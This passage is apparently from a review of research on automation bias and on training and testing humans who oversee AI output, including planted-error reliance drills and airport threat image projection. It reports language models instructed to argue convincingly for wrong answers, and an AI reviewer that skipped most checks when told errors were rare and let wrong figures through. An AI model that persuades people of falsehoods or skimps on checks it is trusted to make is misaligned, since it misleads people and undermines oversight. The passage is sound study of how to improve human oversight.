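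Allowing for some chance variation in the averages, the trained consultants seem to have worked faster in general, whichever brand they chose. Accepting more wrong answers could explain only part of the time difference, even though it takes less time to accept GPT-4's brand than to work out a different one. The share who chose the wrong brand was only about 11 percentage points higher among the trained consultants. To lower the group's average by almost five minutes, each of these additional consultants would have had to finish about 44 minutes sooner than someone who got the case right. That is more than the average time people spent on the case, even without AI.

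The overview did not speed up the shoe task, as it should have if it had simply made the consultants more efficient. On that task, the trained consultants took about four minutes longer than the others with GPT-4 to reach the last question, though the difference could be chance. Consultants had to stay for the full time on the shoe task but could leave the Kleding case whenever they considered it finished, and the trained group seems to have been satisfied sooner. Overconfidence would explain that, so their haste and overconfidence may be related.

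The trained consultants may also have been satisfied sooner because GPT-4 gave them more convincing answers. Many participants told BCG that they found GPT-4's reasons very convincing. If the overview taught people to get better-argued answers out of GPT-4, it also taught them to get better-argued wrong answers, which are harder to catch. In signal detection terms, the training would have lowered sensitivity by changing what the errors looked like, without any change in the person. The trained group's recommendations were somewhat more coherent overall (p of about 0.10). But among consultants who chose the wrong brand, the trained ones did not score higher for coherence than the other GPT-4 users. This result doesn't support the explanation, though it is a weak test because there were only 105 wrong answers across all three groups.

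A warning did help Vicente and Matute's students, but they could check the AI's advice at a glance. The evidence against the brand GPT-4 recommended was in the interview notes, which a consultant had to read closely to see how they changed the meaning of the figures. Knowing that GPT-4 can fail at reasoning doesn't help a consultant much in finding where it failed this time. People may also learn less from watching a trainer's example of a failure than from falling for one themselves, and a different kind of training is based on this idea.

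The warning might have helped a little. The consultants got it in the same half hour as the advice on using GPT-4 well, and no group got one without the other. If the warning raised the catch rate by a few points and the prompting advice lowered it by more, the result would look the same. An employer can't find out from this experiment whether to drop the prompting advice or improve the warning.

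Regardless of group, consultants who had been with BCG for a year or less were about 12 points less likely to choose the right brand, and those who had solved the baseline case were about 11 points more likely to. The gap between the trained and untrained groups hardly changed when Dell'Acqua and colleagues controlled for familiarity with chatbots, prompting and how language models work.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

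Half an hour is very little training, and a longer course might do better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

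Physicians given the original recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians given planted errors also chose the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

If these averages cover all six cases, they understate how much the errors misled people. Everyone got the original recommendations on three of the cases. If both groups did equally well on those, the whole gap comes from the other three, where the group given erroneous recommendations named the right diagnosis only about 62% of the time. Some physicians in that group never saw the errors, since only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the rest did as well as the group with error-free advice, a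 rough estimate is that the trained physicians who did consult it were right about half the time on the cases with errors.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect physicians from errors of this kind. It doesn't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points to the planted errors, in which case the course prevented a lot of harm, or they might have lost the same 14.

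The comparison group had error-free advice on every case, so part of the 14-point gap reflects help that the other group did not get, rather than harm from the errors. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's registration, nevertheless treats a larger gap as a sign of stronger automation bias. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the gap came from help.

Language models can help physicians considerably with diagnostic reasoning. In an earlier Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all the participants had taken AI training, but only some could use a language model. Those who could averaged 71.4 on a diagnostic reasoning score, as Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports, and clearly outscored the others. This is the best argument for training physicians to use AI. The trial doesn't show what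 the training contributed, though, because here too all the participants had received it.

The training left room for improvement. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer ChatGPT model, accuracy cues next to the recommendations raised scores by 7.6 points. A lecture also doesn't seem to be enough for beginners. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits before practising diagnosis with a chatbot, but they did not reliably tell when its influence was helpful or harmful.

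The consultants' experiment is the better evidence of how training affects error detection, despite its shorter course, because the training was randomly assigned. It doesn't show that 20 hours of training would do harm. To find out whether it would, researchers would have to give a long course to some physicians and not to others, then test both groups on wrong and correct recommendations.

### Does knowing about AI make people overconfident?

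Research on how well people judge their own AI-assisted work gives some support to BCG's suspicion about overconfidence. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use a language model to help them solve logic problems of the kind used to select law students. Koch (2026) reports in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of this research, that participants scored about 3 points above the usual level for the test but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. In effect, someone who overestimates their score by 4 points has missed at least four wrong answers.

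On tests like this, the people who do worst usually overestimate themselves the most. When people used AI, that pattern weakened or disappeared. Koch attributes this to people judging themselves by the quality of the output, which AI makes look good for everyone. If this is right, skilled people who use AI lose some of their advantage in knowing when they are wrong.

Fernandes and colleagues also found that people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately, and that those with more technical knowledge were more confident and less precise. This correlation doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident, because people who think highly of their abilities might also be more inclined to take up new technology. Still, it agrees with some of the earlier evidence. Beck's participants accepted more wrong values if they had a favourable view of AI, and the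 AI label clearly swayed the Greek teachers who felt confident with technology. The consultants' experiment is a partial exception, since across its three groups, consultants who were open to new technology were about as likely as the others to choose the right Kleding brand.

But overconfidence can also make people reject too much of AI's output. Koch cites an experiment with 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their competence tended to rely on AI too little. Koch also cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues. Workers who trusted AI more put less effort into critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities evaluated its output more actively.

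The effect of confidence on error detection depends on what people are confident about. A consultant who trusts her own reading of the interviews has a reason to question GPT-4's choice of brand, while one who trusts her ability to get good answers out of GPT-4 has a reason to accept it. A lesson in prompting is likely to strengthen her confidence in her prompting, and may do so quickly, because she can see her results improve within minutes. It doesn't improve her ability to read an interview, which the Kleding case required.

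## Training people by letting them experience AI failures

The trainer told BCG's consultants that GPT-4 could fail at reasoning and showed them an example. Another kind of training lets people fall for an error themselves. Trainees work with an AI, or a simulation of one, that is sometimes wrong. They commit to a judgement on each output before finding out whether they were right. For example, a programmer might approve the instalment function because its tests pass and learn a minute later that it loses a cent.

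She has to commit to a judgment first because errors tend to look obvious once someone points them out. If she saw the missing cent on a slide, she could easily believe she would have caught it. She needs the feedback because a reviewer who misses an error at work may never hear about it, or may hear months later from a customer.

The method is older than language models. Much of the evidence for it comes from experiments in which engineering students looked after a simulated spacecraft.

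### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the review that traced complacency and automation bias to attention, ran these experiments with colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Participants supervised a life-support system that kept cabin conditions such as oxygen and pressure within safe limits until a valve or sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the aid against the system's own readings, but they had to click on each reading to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds. The clicks showed the researchers what each participant had checked. Participants also had two side tasks competing for their attention, one of which was to write down a reading every minute.

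Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used this set-up to test what people learn when an aid fails to announce faults. Their 24 students (one later excluded for not following the procedure) practised finding and repairing faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers told all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. Ten faults occurred during this practice. The aid announced all ten to half of the students but missed two for the other half. After each 20-minute unit, the experimenter told the second group how well they had done at detecting faults.

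The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, then failed to announce the tenth. It also missed the 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Only warned | Warned, and had experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
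| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about three quarters | about three quarters |

The groups were small, and the percentages at the first miss correspond to eight people out of ten and two out of eleven. Still, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and the warning can't explain it because everyone had heard it. The students who had experienced missed alarms checked about a third more readings while the aid was silent.

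The gap had closed by the second miss. Bahner and colleagues take this as more evidence that people learn from failures, since the warned students had by then learned the same lesson from the first miss. If so, one failure was enough for most of them. The benefit of training is that people learn the lesson before a mistake can do harm, whereas a radiologist who learns it on the job may do so by missing a tumour.

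Practice with missed alarms did not help students catch the wrong diagnosis at the end. It had made them watch the system more closely during quiet periods, but they checked diagnoses no more carefully than the other students. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

An earlier experiment by the same group showed the reverse pattern. As Bahner and colleagues summarise it, the aid gave some trainees wrong diagnoses during practice, and these trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard a warning. But in an exploratory analysis, they looked at no more readings than the others while the aid was silent.

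People seem to have learned which part of the aid to distrust. Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable, and it is for people using the aid, because a fault in one function is a poor reason to doubt another that works. But it also means that a training course has to include every kind of failure that matters. The spacecraft's aid had two main functions, so it had two obvious ways to fail. A language model can invent a source, misread a table or leave out a condition that changes the answer, and nobody has a complete list of its possible failures. It is unclear whether practice with one kind of failure helps people catch another, and the Berlin results are a reason to doubt it.

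### Whether training prevents automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that simple practice can't overcome complacency. Manzey also worked on the experiments that appear to contradict these conclusions. Part of the apparent conflict comes from the word "prevent", and much of the rest depends on what counts as training.

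The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka tested whether explaining the problem to people helps. In the second experiment of her NASA report, Skitka had 144 students fly simulated flights, alone or in pairs, with an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. She told one group that they could check the directives against their instruments, and another that they had to. She told a third group to verify every directive and also explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

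The third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 in the group that could check and 3.31 in the group that had to check. None of the training reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Neither the word "Verify" next to each directive nor a second crew member affected either kind of error, although the second crew member also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern when they published the study in an aviation journal.

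Professional aircrews benefited even less. Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tried display prompts and explicit training about automation bias with them, and reported in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001) that neither had an effect.

Explaining the problem therefore cut students' commission errors by a third, but it did not change their omission errors and had no measurable effect on pilots. These results are a good reason to be pessimistic about explanations, but they are only weak evidence about experience. The explanation may have reduced only commission errors because a wrong directive appears on the screen, where it can remind a student of the briefing, while nothing appears when the aid fails to announce an event. To catch that event, people have to check their instruments constantly, and most participants in Berlin did that only after missing a fault.

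A later Berlin experiment tested whether experiencing an aid's failures reduces commission errors too. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) studied 88 students who had passed a test of finding faults by hand and had been told that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the experiment was wrong. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a final wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

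Eleven mistakes are too few to put a firm figure on the benefit. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) cites earlier experiments with this aid in which the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% to 75%, so only comparisons within an experiment mean much. The longest session lasted about two hours, so the results don't show whether the lesson would last through a month of correct diagnoses. Both of the students who fell for the error despite an earlier failure had seen 20 correct diagnoses in between, which may or may not be a coincidence.

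Five of the eleven had looked at every reading they needed, but four of those five seem not to have taken in what they saw. Training people to click on more readings won't help much with this.

So experiencing failures does reduce automation bias, at least for a few hours and for the kind of failure people have seen. The review is still right that training doesn't prevent the bias, in the sense that some people still follow wrong advice after it. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) also criticised training as a favoured response to over-reliance because it leaves some causes untouched.

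The Berlin students had spent hours diagnosing faults without the aid, so they, like Vicente and Matute's students, already knew how to check the advice. If someone can't judge an AI's answers independently, seeing it fail might teach them only to be suspicious of it.

### Learning how far to trust a language model

Unlike a spacecraft aid that displays a diagnosis, a language model can argue for one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to discount a model that keeps arguing for wrong answers. Students first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and got about half of them right. They then discussed some of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer. The students knew that the model might be wrong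 and were told to think critically.

In the third experiment, with 420 students, the model argued for either the right answer or the wrong one on all of the first four questions. Some students learned the correct answer after each question and others never did. On the fifth question, the model always argued against an answer that the student had got right, with an average confidence of 95%.

| Share of students who gave up their correct answer after talking to the model | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
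|---|---|---|
| With feedback after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be chance, so the model's record had no detectable effect without feedback. A model that had been wrong every time still persuaded nearly half of the students in that condition to abandon something they knew. Much of its persuasiveness came from its arguments. Other students saw only a one-line hint with the model's answer, and across all conditions the hint persuaded 17%, compared with 42% for a conversation.

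In two earlier experiments, the final question was the one students had been least sure about. A model that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61% of students who received feedback and 89% of those who did not. The 89% was almost the same share as for a model with a perfect record, although students rated the faulty model as wrong somewhat more often. Like Skitka's students, who underestimated their aid and followed it anyway, they had a vague sense that the advisor was unreliable but were still persuaded by it.

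As in the Berlin experiments, a warning did little and experience did more. But the students mostly learned how often the model was wrong, which is less than an overseer needs. In the first experiment, the model sometimes argued for the true answer on the final question. Across all groups, students accepted its answer 76% of the time when true and 82% of the time when false. If resisting a false answer counts as a catch and resisting a true one as a false alarm, the catch rate was 18% and the false alarm rate 24%. That gives a $d'$ of about −0.2, indistinguishable from zero in a group of this size. Feedback made the students more willing to object but gave them no visible ability to tell good arguments from bad ones.

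They did better when they knew something about the question. On the first question of the first two experiments, which students had answered confidently, the model persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Even so, these experiments favour general distrust. A student can learn from four failures to distrust everything the model argues for, which is the right policy when the model is always wrong but a poor one when it is usually right.

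People may also fail to learn from the feedback they get. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks of ten questions each. The assistant was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about pictures. For each question, participants either answered themselves or left it to the assistant. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

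Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with a Bayesian benchmark, which treats someone's initial expectation as if it were a number of answers they had already seen. If a person starts out believing that the AI is right with probability $p_0$, and holds this belief as firmly as if it rested on $S$ earlier answers, then after $c$ correct answers and $f$ wrong ones they should believe

$$p = \frac{S\,p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

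Suppose someone expects the assistant to be right 80% of the time and gives that expectation as much weight as ten earlier answers. After a grammar task with three right answers and seven wrong ones, the benchmark estimate would drop to 11/20, or 55%. On average, participants moved only about half as far as the benchmark, which would leave this person still expecting the assistant to be right about 68% of the time.

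The average combines two kinds of response. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, found that people didn't change their estimate after feedback 67.3% of the time. When they did change it, they changed it by nearly as much as the benchmark. Some of the unchanged estimates may reflect rounding or fatigue, as the researchers point out, and a person can become a little more doubtful without moving a slider. But people decided whether to use the assistant mainly by how accurate they believed it was, so feedback that doesn't change this belief probably doesn't change how much they rely on the assistant.

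This seems to conflict with the Berlin study, where a single wrong diagnosis sharply reduced trust. Surprise could explain the difference. In the reanalysis, the gap between what people expected and what happened predicted whether they changed their estimate. The Berlin students had been working with an aid they considered reliable, while another wrong answer from an assistant that had just failed at grammar five times would not have been much of a surprise. If surprise is the explanation, a training exercise needs errors that trainees don't expect, and a long run of obvious ones will soon stop teaching them anything.

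Beliefs about the assistant's accuracy also carried over between tasks. People whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although the assistant's accuracy on grammar did not predict its accuracy on pictures. In the Berlin experiment, by contrast, people treated the aid's two functions separately. Both results may be right, because the first experiment measured estimates and the Berlin one measured clicks. That would be awkward for trainers, because general doubt would carry over to a new task but the habit of checking would not.

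People can also learn from a model's expressions of doubt. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were of a type that can indicate cancer. They first judged 100 cells, seeing the correct answer after each one, then practised with predictions from an image classifier that was right 94% of the time, and finally took a test without the classifier. Everyone practised with the same classifier, but one group saw cautious probabilities that understated its accuracy, another saw probabilities that matched its accuracy, and a third saw only its verdicts.

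Only the first group became better calibrated, meaning that of the cells they called 80% likely to be of this type, closer to 80% were. Their calibration error fell from about 0.06 to 0.04, where zero is perfect. But they improved no more than the others at telling the cells apart. They had mainly learned to be less sure of themselves, apparently by imitating the classifier's cautious estimates. An overseer who is less sure might check more, though the experiment didn't test that. People could also become more sure of themselves by working with a confident AI, since the paper cites an experiment in which people's confidence drifted towards that of the AI they worked with. Working with a chatbot that sounds certain about everything may therefore be poor training, even if the chatbot is usually right.

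### Tutorials on where a model fails

To raise $d'$, training has to teach people which outputs to doubt. Some researchers have built short courses, often called *onboarding*, around one model's weaknesses. Hussein Mozannar, Arvind Satyanarayan and David Sontag tested an early version in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2022). Trainees decided whether to rely on the AI for a question, saw whether that was the right choice, looked at similar questions, and wrote down a rule about what the AI was good or bad at.

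About half of the trainees wrote down an accurate rule. They answered 63% of the test questions correctly, compared with 54% for trainees whose rules were wrong and 57% for untrained people who could see the AI's answers. The training may not explain the 63%, because people who can work out a good rule may already be better at such questions. But the other half's low score suggests that a wrong idea of where an AI fails may be worse than none.

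In a later version, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) gave trainees the rule instead of leaving them to find it. An algorithm looked for groups of cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in plain words. Trainees practised on examples from each group and got feedback along with the description. This raised people's accuracy by about five percentage points when they used an AI to look for traffic lights in degraded street images, but had no clear benefit when they used a language model to answer exam-style questions. On the traffic-light task, people who got advice about when to trust the AI but no practice did worse than people who got neither, so the practice seems to have been necessary, at least for that task.

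Much more general teaching can also help. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied people using a model on cases unlike those it had learned from, where models tend to make more mistakes. People relied on the model more on these cases than on familiar ones. Making them aware that its accuracy could differ between kinds of data reduced this over-reliance, but showing them the data's distribution and the model's performance on it didn't seem to help. A rule people can remember may be more useful than a chart they have to interpret, though one experiment can't establish that.

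These courses depend on knowing where the model makes mistakes, which someone has to work out in advance from cases with known answers. That knowledge goes out of date whenever the model changes. A reviewer who learned in 2024 to look for miscounted letters in a chatbot's answers would mostly waste time doing so with a current one. Worse, a reviewer who remembers where the old model failed may feel safe trusting the new one everywhere else.

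The medical students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* practised with a chatbot but had no such map. All 185 ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted the chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65, fell for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the chatbot as more influential than the unchanged students did, so the researchers doubt that students could tell whether it had helped or hurt their accuracy.

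The exercise made students commit to an answer first, which also let the researchers see whose answers got worse. But it had no comparison group, and the published results describe the students' accuracy during the exercise, so they don't show whether it made anyone a better overseer. The researchers recommend a teacher-led debriefing, where the 26 students could learn that the chatbot had talked them out of a better answer. The Berlin experiments suggest that learning this may be the most useful part of the exercise.

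### Learning too much distrust

People who see an AI fail may start to reject its good advice as well. Psychologists have called this *algorithm aversion* since Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed that people were less willing to use a statistical model after watching it make forecasting errors, even if they had seen it forecast better than a human. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, students who saw a wrong diagnosis at the start trusted the aid less than the other students did for the rest of the session, although their trust slowly recovered as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses.

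This distrust seems to have done little harm. The students who had seen the aid fail early checked 97% of the relevant readings before accepting a correct diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and took no longer on average. A student who doubted a correct diagnosis could confirm it by looking at the readings. Distrust is more of a problem when people can't check, because then the only way to act on it is to reject the advice.

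The students who argued with GPT-4.5 were closer to that position. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, a record of four wrong answers reduced the model's influence more when it then argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. The difference was about 28 percentage points of confidence (p = 0.04). The experiment made many comparisons, so this may be a fluke. If the effect is real, the students overcorrected by growing more resistant to answers they should have accepted.

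For now, people seem more likely to trust language models too much than too little. In the same experiment, a model that had been wrong half of the time still persuaded 80% of students on the final question. In another experiment, students followed a language model's advice 83% of the time and another person's advice 65% of the time. The strong form of algorithm aversion may describe people's past attitudes toward statistical formulas better than their attitudes toward chatbots that give fluent explanations.

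The same lesson can also help one trainee and harm another. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, who had linked overestimating oneself to relying on AI too little, tested a tutorial that showed people that AI advice can be wrong. The tutorial helped people judge their own ability more accurately. Those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, but the tutorial may have led those who had underestimated themselves to rely on it less appropriately. A trainer therefore has to find out whether each trainee relies on AI too much or too little.

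If half the outputs in an exercise are wrong, trainees see plenty of errors but may get used to objecting far more often than they should at work. A reviewer with a $d'$ of 2 who kept the threshold that suits such an exercise would reject 16% of good outputs on the job. But at a realistic error rate of 5%, trainees who spent an hour on 60 outputs would see only about three errors, too few to learn much from. A course could start with many errors, so that people learn to recognise them, and then move to realistic rates, perhaps with errors planted in their everyday work. None of these experiments tried that sequence.

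## Testing overseers with planted errors

Employers can also plant errors in everyday work to measure what share of errors reviewers catch. Natural errors are hard to use for this because nobody knows how many there were. If a programmer sends back three faulty functions in a month, her catch rate could be 100% or 10%, depending on how many other faulty functions she approved. To find out, somebody would have to recheck her approvals. If the AI is wrong once in 100 outputs, finding 100 errors means rechecking about 10,000 outputs.

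In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how to measure the time that AI saves, Solomon Lijo had an AI reviewer check short financial briefs with planted errors and planned to compare the results with its performance on natural errors. The comparison was impossible because the AI that drafted the briefs made no natural errors in 140 of them.

### How a reliance drill works

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations routinely run *reliance drills*, in which they secretly put a mistake into the AI output a worker receives and see whether the worker notices. It compares these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send their staff to see who falls for them.

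One of their examples is a doctor who uses AI to draft replies to patients. The clinic first chooses what kind of mistake to plant, which should be serious enough to affect a patient's health but not so obvious that anyone would notice it. Someone can then edit the draft by hand or instruct the model to make the mistake. When Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to give a convincing false answer to an exam question about a heart sound, it attributed the sound to a narrowed valve instead of a hole between two heart chambers.

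The clinic then assesses the risk and runs the drill, perhaps on one email in a thousand. If the doctor tries to send the faulty reply, the clinic tells them about the mistake immediately. It also checks whether the drill did any harm, and chooses a remedy. Hunter and colleagues would begin with a warning and move on to a course if the doctor keeps missing errors. If many doctors fail, the clinic may need to add checks or even stop using the AI.

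General warnings have a poor record, but a drill warns doctors just after they have fallen for a mistake. The Berlin students became more careful after falling for one, so a drill might train people as well as test them. Hunter and colleagues suggest a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted errors followed by feedback. They report no results from such a trial.

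A failed drill doesn't show why the doctor missed the error. Hunter and colleagues call people over-reliant if they follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. But some doctors who send the faulty reply wouldn't have known the right answer anyway, and they need medical knowledge more than a reminder to be careful. The clinic could tell over-reliance from lack of knowledge by giving doctors similar questions without AI.

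### What airports have found

Airports have planted fake threats in baggage scans for more than 20 years. *Threat image projection* adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a passenger's real bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately reveals whether the threat was fictional. It also alerts screeners when they miss a planted threat. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few planted threats must take extra training.

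Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners saw at one airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more of the planted threats also did better in the covert tests. A planted-threat score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the smuggled item. The scores therefore reflect screeners' ability to detect real items, but they overstate how much screeners catch, since screeners found 79% of the smuggled items and a larger share of the planted ones.

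It is harder to say whether planting threats makes screeners better at finding real ones. Screeners caught a growing share of the planted threats over the four years, but Buser and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. Laboratory experiments provide more direct evidence.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls. Ordinary displays contained a T 10% of the time. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that all contained a T, and gave feedback on these, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below about 2%. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making Ts seem more common rather than from the feedback.

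Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less encouraging result with simulated tumours. They compared one reader who also saw planted targets with two readers who saw none, which took about the same amount of work. The planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people shown planted targets caught more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets. The comparison was demanding because a second reader is also a safeguard. In earlier experiments that Chen and Howe review, a burst of frequent targets also made people more willing to report a target. It improved sensitivity among professional baggage screeners and cell examiners, but not in the original experiment.

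So planted errors reliably change how often people expect errors, but may or may not make people better at recognising them. The change in expectations alone can matter a great deal. If planted errors raise the error rate from 1% to 3%, the earlier reviewer with a $d'$ of 2, using the best criterion for each rate, catches 23% of errors instead of 10%, and the false-alarm rate is still only 0.3%. An employer who mainly fears missed errors should welcome even a smaller shift in this direction.

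It also means a drill measures people who are expecting drills. If the employer stops planting errors, the catch rate may fall below the measured figure. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials, which is a reason to spread planted errors out and keep planting them.

Lijo's experiment found that how much an AI reviewer checked depended strongly on how many errors it expected. Its instructions set a penalty for each check and each missed error. When Lijo told it truthfully that 30% of the drafts contained an error, it always checked and let no wrong figures through. When he told it that only 3% did, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked at a line that exposed it, so errors got through only because it hadn't looked at those lines. Human overseers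 don't work from a list of penalties and might respond less sharply to the error rate they're told.

### Safety and consent

The organisation must be able to intercept a wrong output before it has any effect outside the drill. In the clinic's case, the email system can block anything the doctor tries to send during a drill. Hunter and colleagues would also let doctors suspend drills when a message is urgent, or have a manager time the drills to avoid emergencies. But a doctor who reads a wrong dose on a screen and tells it to a nurse has acted before any software can block it. Where decisions are this fast or can't be undone, drills belong in a training environment, even though people may behave differently there. Hunter and colleagues put nuclear command in this category.

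A screener at an airport who catches a planted threat has to inspect the bag again without it, since the bag may also contain a real threat. Likewise, a programmer who catches a bug planted in an AI's code should still review the original code.

A drill deceives the people it tests, but an employer can tell reviewers that drills happen, and even ask for their agreement, while keeping only the timing and content secret. Airport screeners know that planted images measure their performance. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets because a hospital couldn't deceive its radiologists, and the targets still affected how people searched. In their first experiment, people spent an average of 22.8 seconds searching before deciding that nothing was there, compared with 13.5 seconds without planted targets.

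Even announced drills can damage trust. Hunter and colleagues warn that workers may feel anxious about being tricked, start rejecting good output, or turn to AI tools their employer doesn't monitor. They recommend debriefing workers after each drill and attending to morale. The consequences of failing probably matter as much. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which gives staff more reason to resent the test and look for ways around it.

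Leigh Coney, a business consultant, has suggested a gentler version, according to American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*. Companies would occasionally plant errors in AI output, track whether reviewers caught them and share the results anonymously with the whole team. The article names no bank that does this, but banks do seem to recognise the problem. In a survey it describes of 230 US bank professionals, the most common answer, chosen by 34%, was that automation bias was the human factor that most threatened their AI safety framework.

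### How many errors a drill needs

Hunter and colleagues would flag a worker who misses a single planted error as potentially over-reliant. That may be a reason to talk to the worker, but it says little about how many errors they usually catch. Even 15 planted errors give only a rough idea. If a reviewer catches a share $\hat p$ of $n$ errors, a standard 95% interval for the true catch rate (the Wilson interval) is

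$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The table applies this to a reviewer who catches 80% of the planted errors and reads 50 outputs a day.

| Planted errors caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Working days if 1 output in 50 has a planted error | Working days if 1 in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 15 | 55% to 93% | 15 | 300 |
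| 24 of 30 | 63% to 90% | 30 | 600 |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 100 | 2,000 |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 85% | 200 | 4,000 |

A reviewer who catches 12 of 15 planted errors might be excellent or might miss nearly half of all errors. At the clinic example's rate of one planted error per 1,000 outputs, planting 100 would take about nine years. But planting enough errors to measure one person within a few months makes errors seem much more common than they are.

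Measuring a change takes even more planted errors. If a course raises someone's catch rate from 60% to 80%, an employer needs about 80 errors before the course and 80 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

A team's catch rate is easier to measure than one reviewer's. Twenty reviewers who are each given 15 planted errors make 300 judgements in total, which would be enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about five points if the judgements were independent. The real uncertainty is larger, because some reviewers miss more than others and they may all miss the same well-hidden error.

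Ranking individual airport screeners also takes many planted threats. Buser and colleagues split each screener's planted threats in half and checked whether the same people did well on both halves. They needed roughly 100 threats per screener for a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. For decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory training, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 threats on average.

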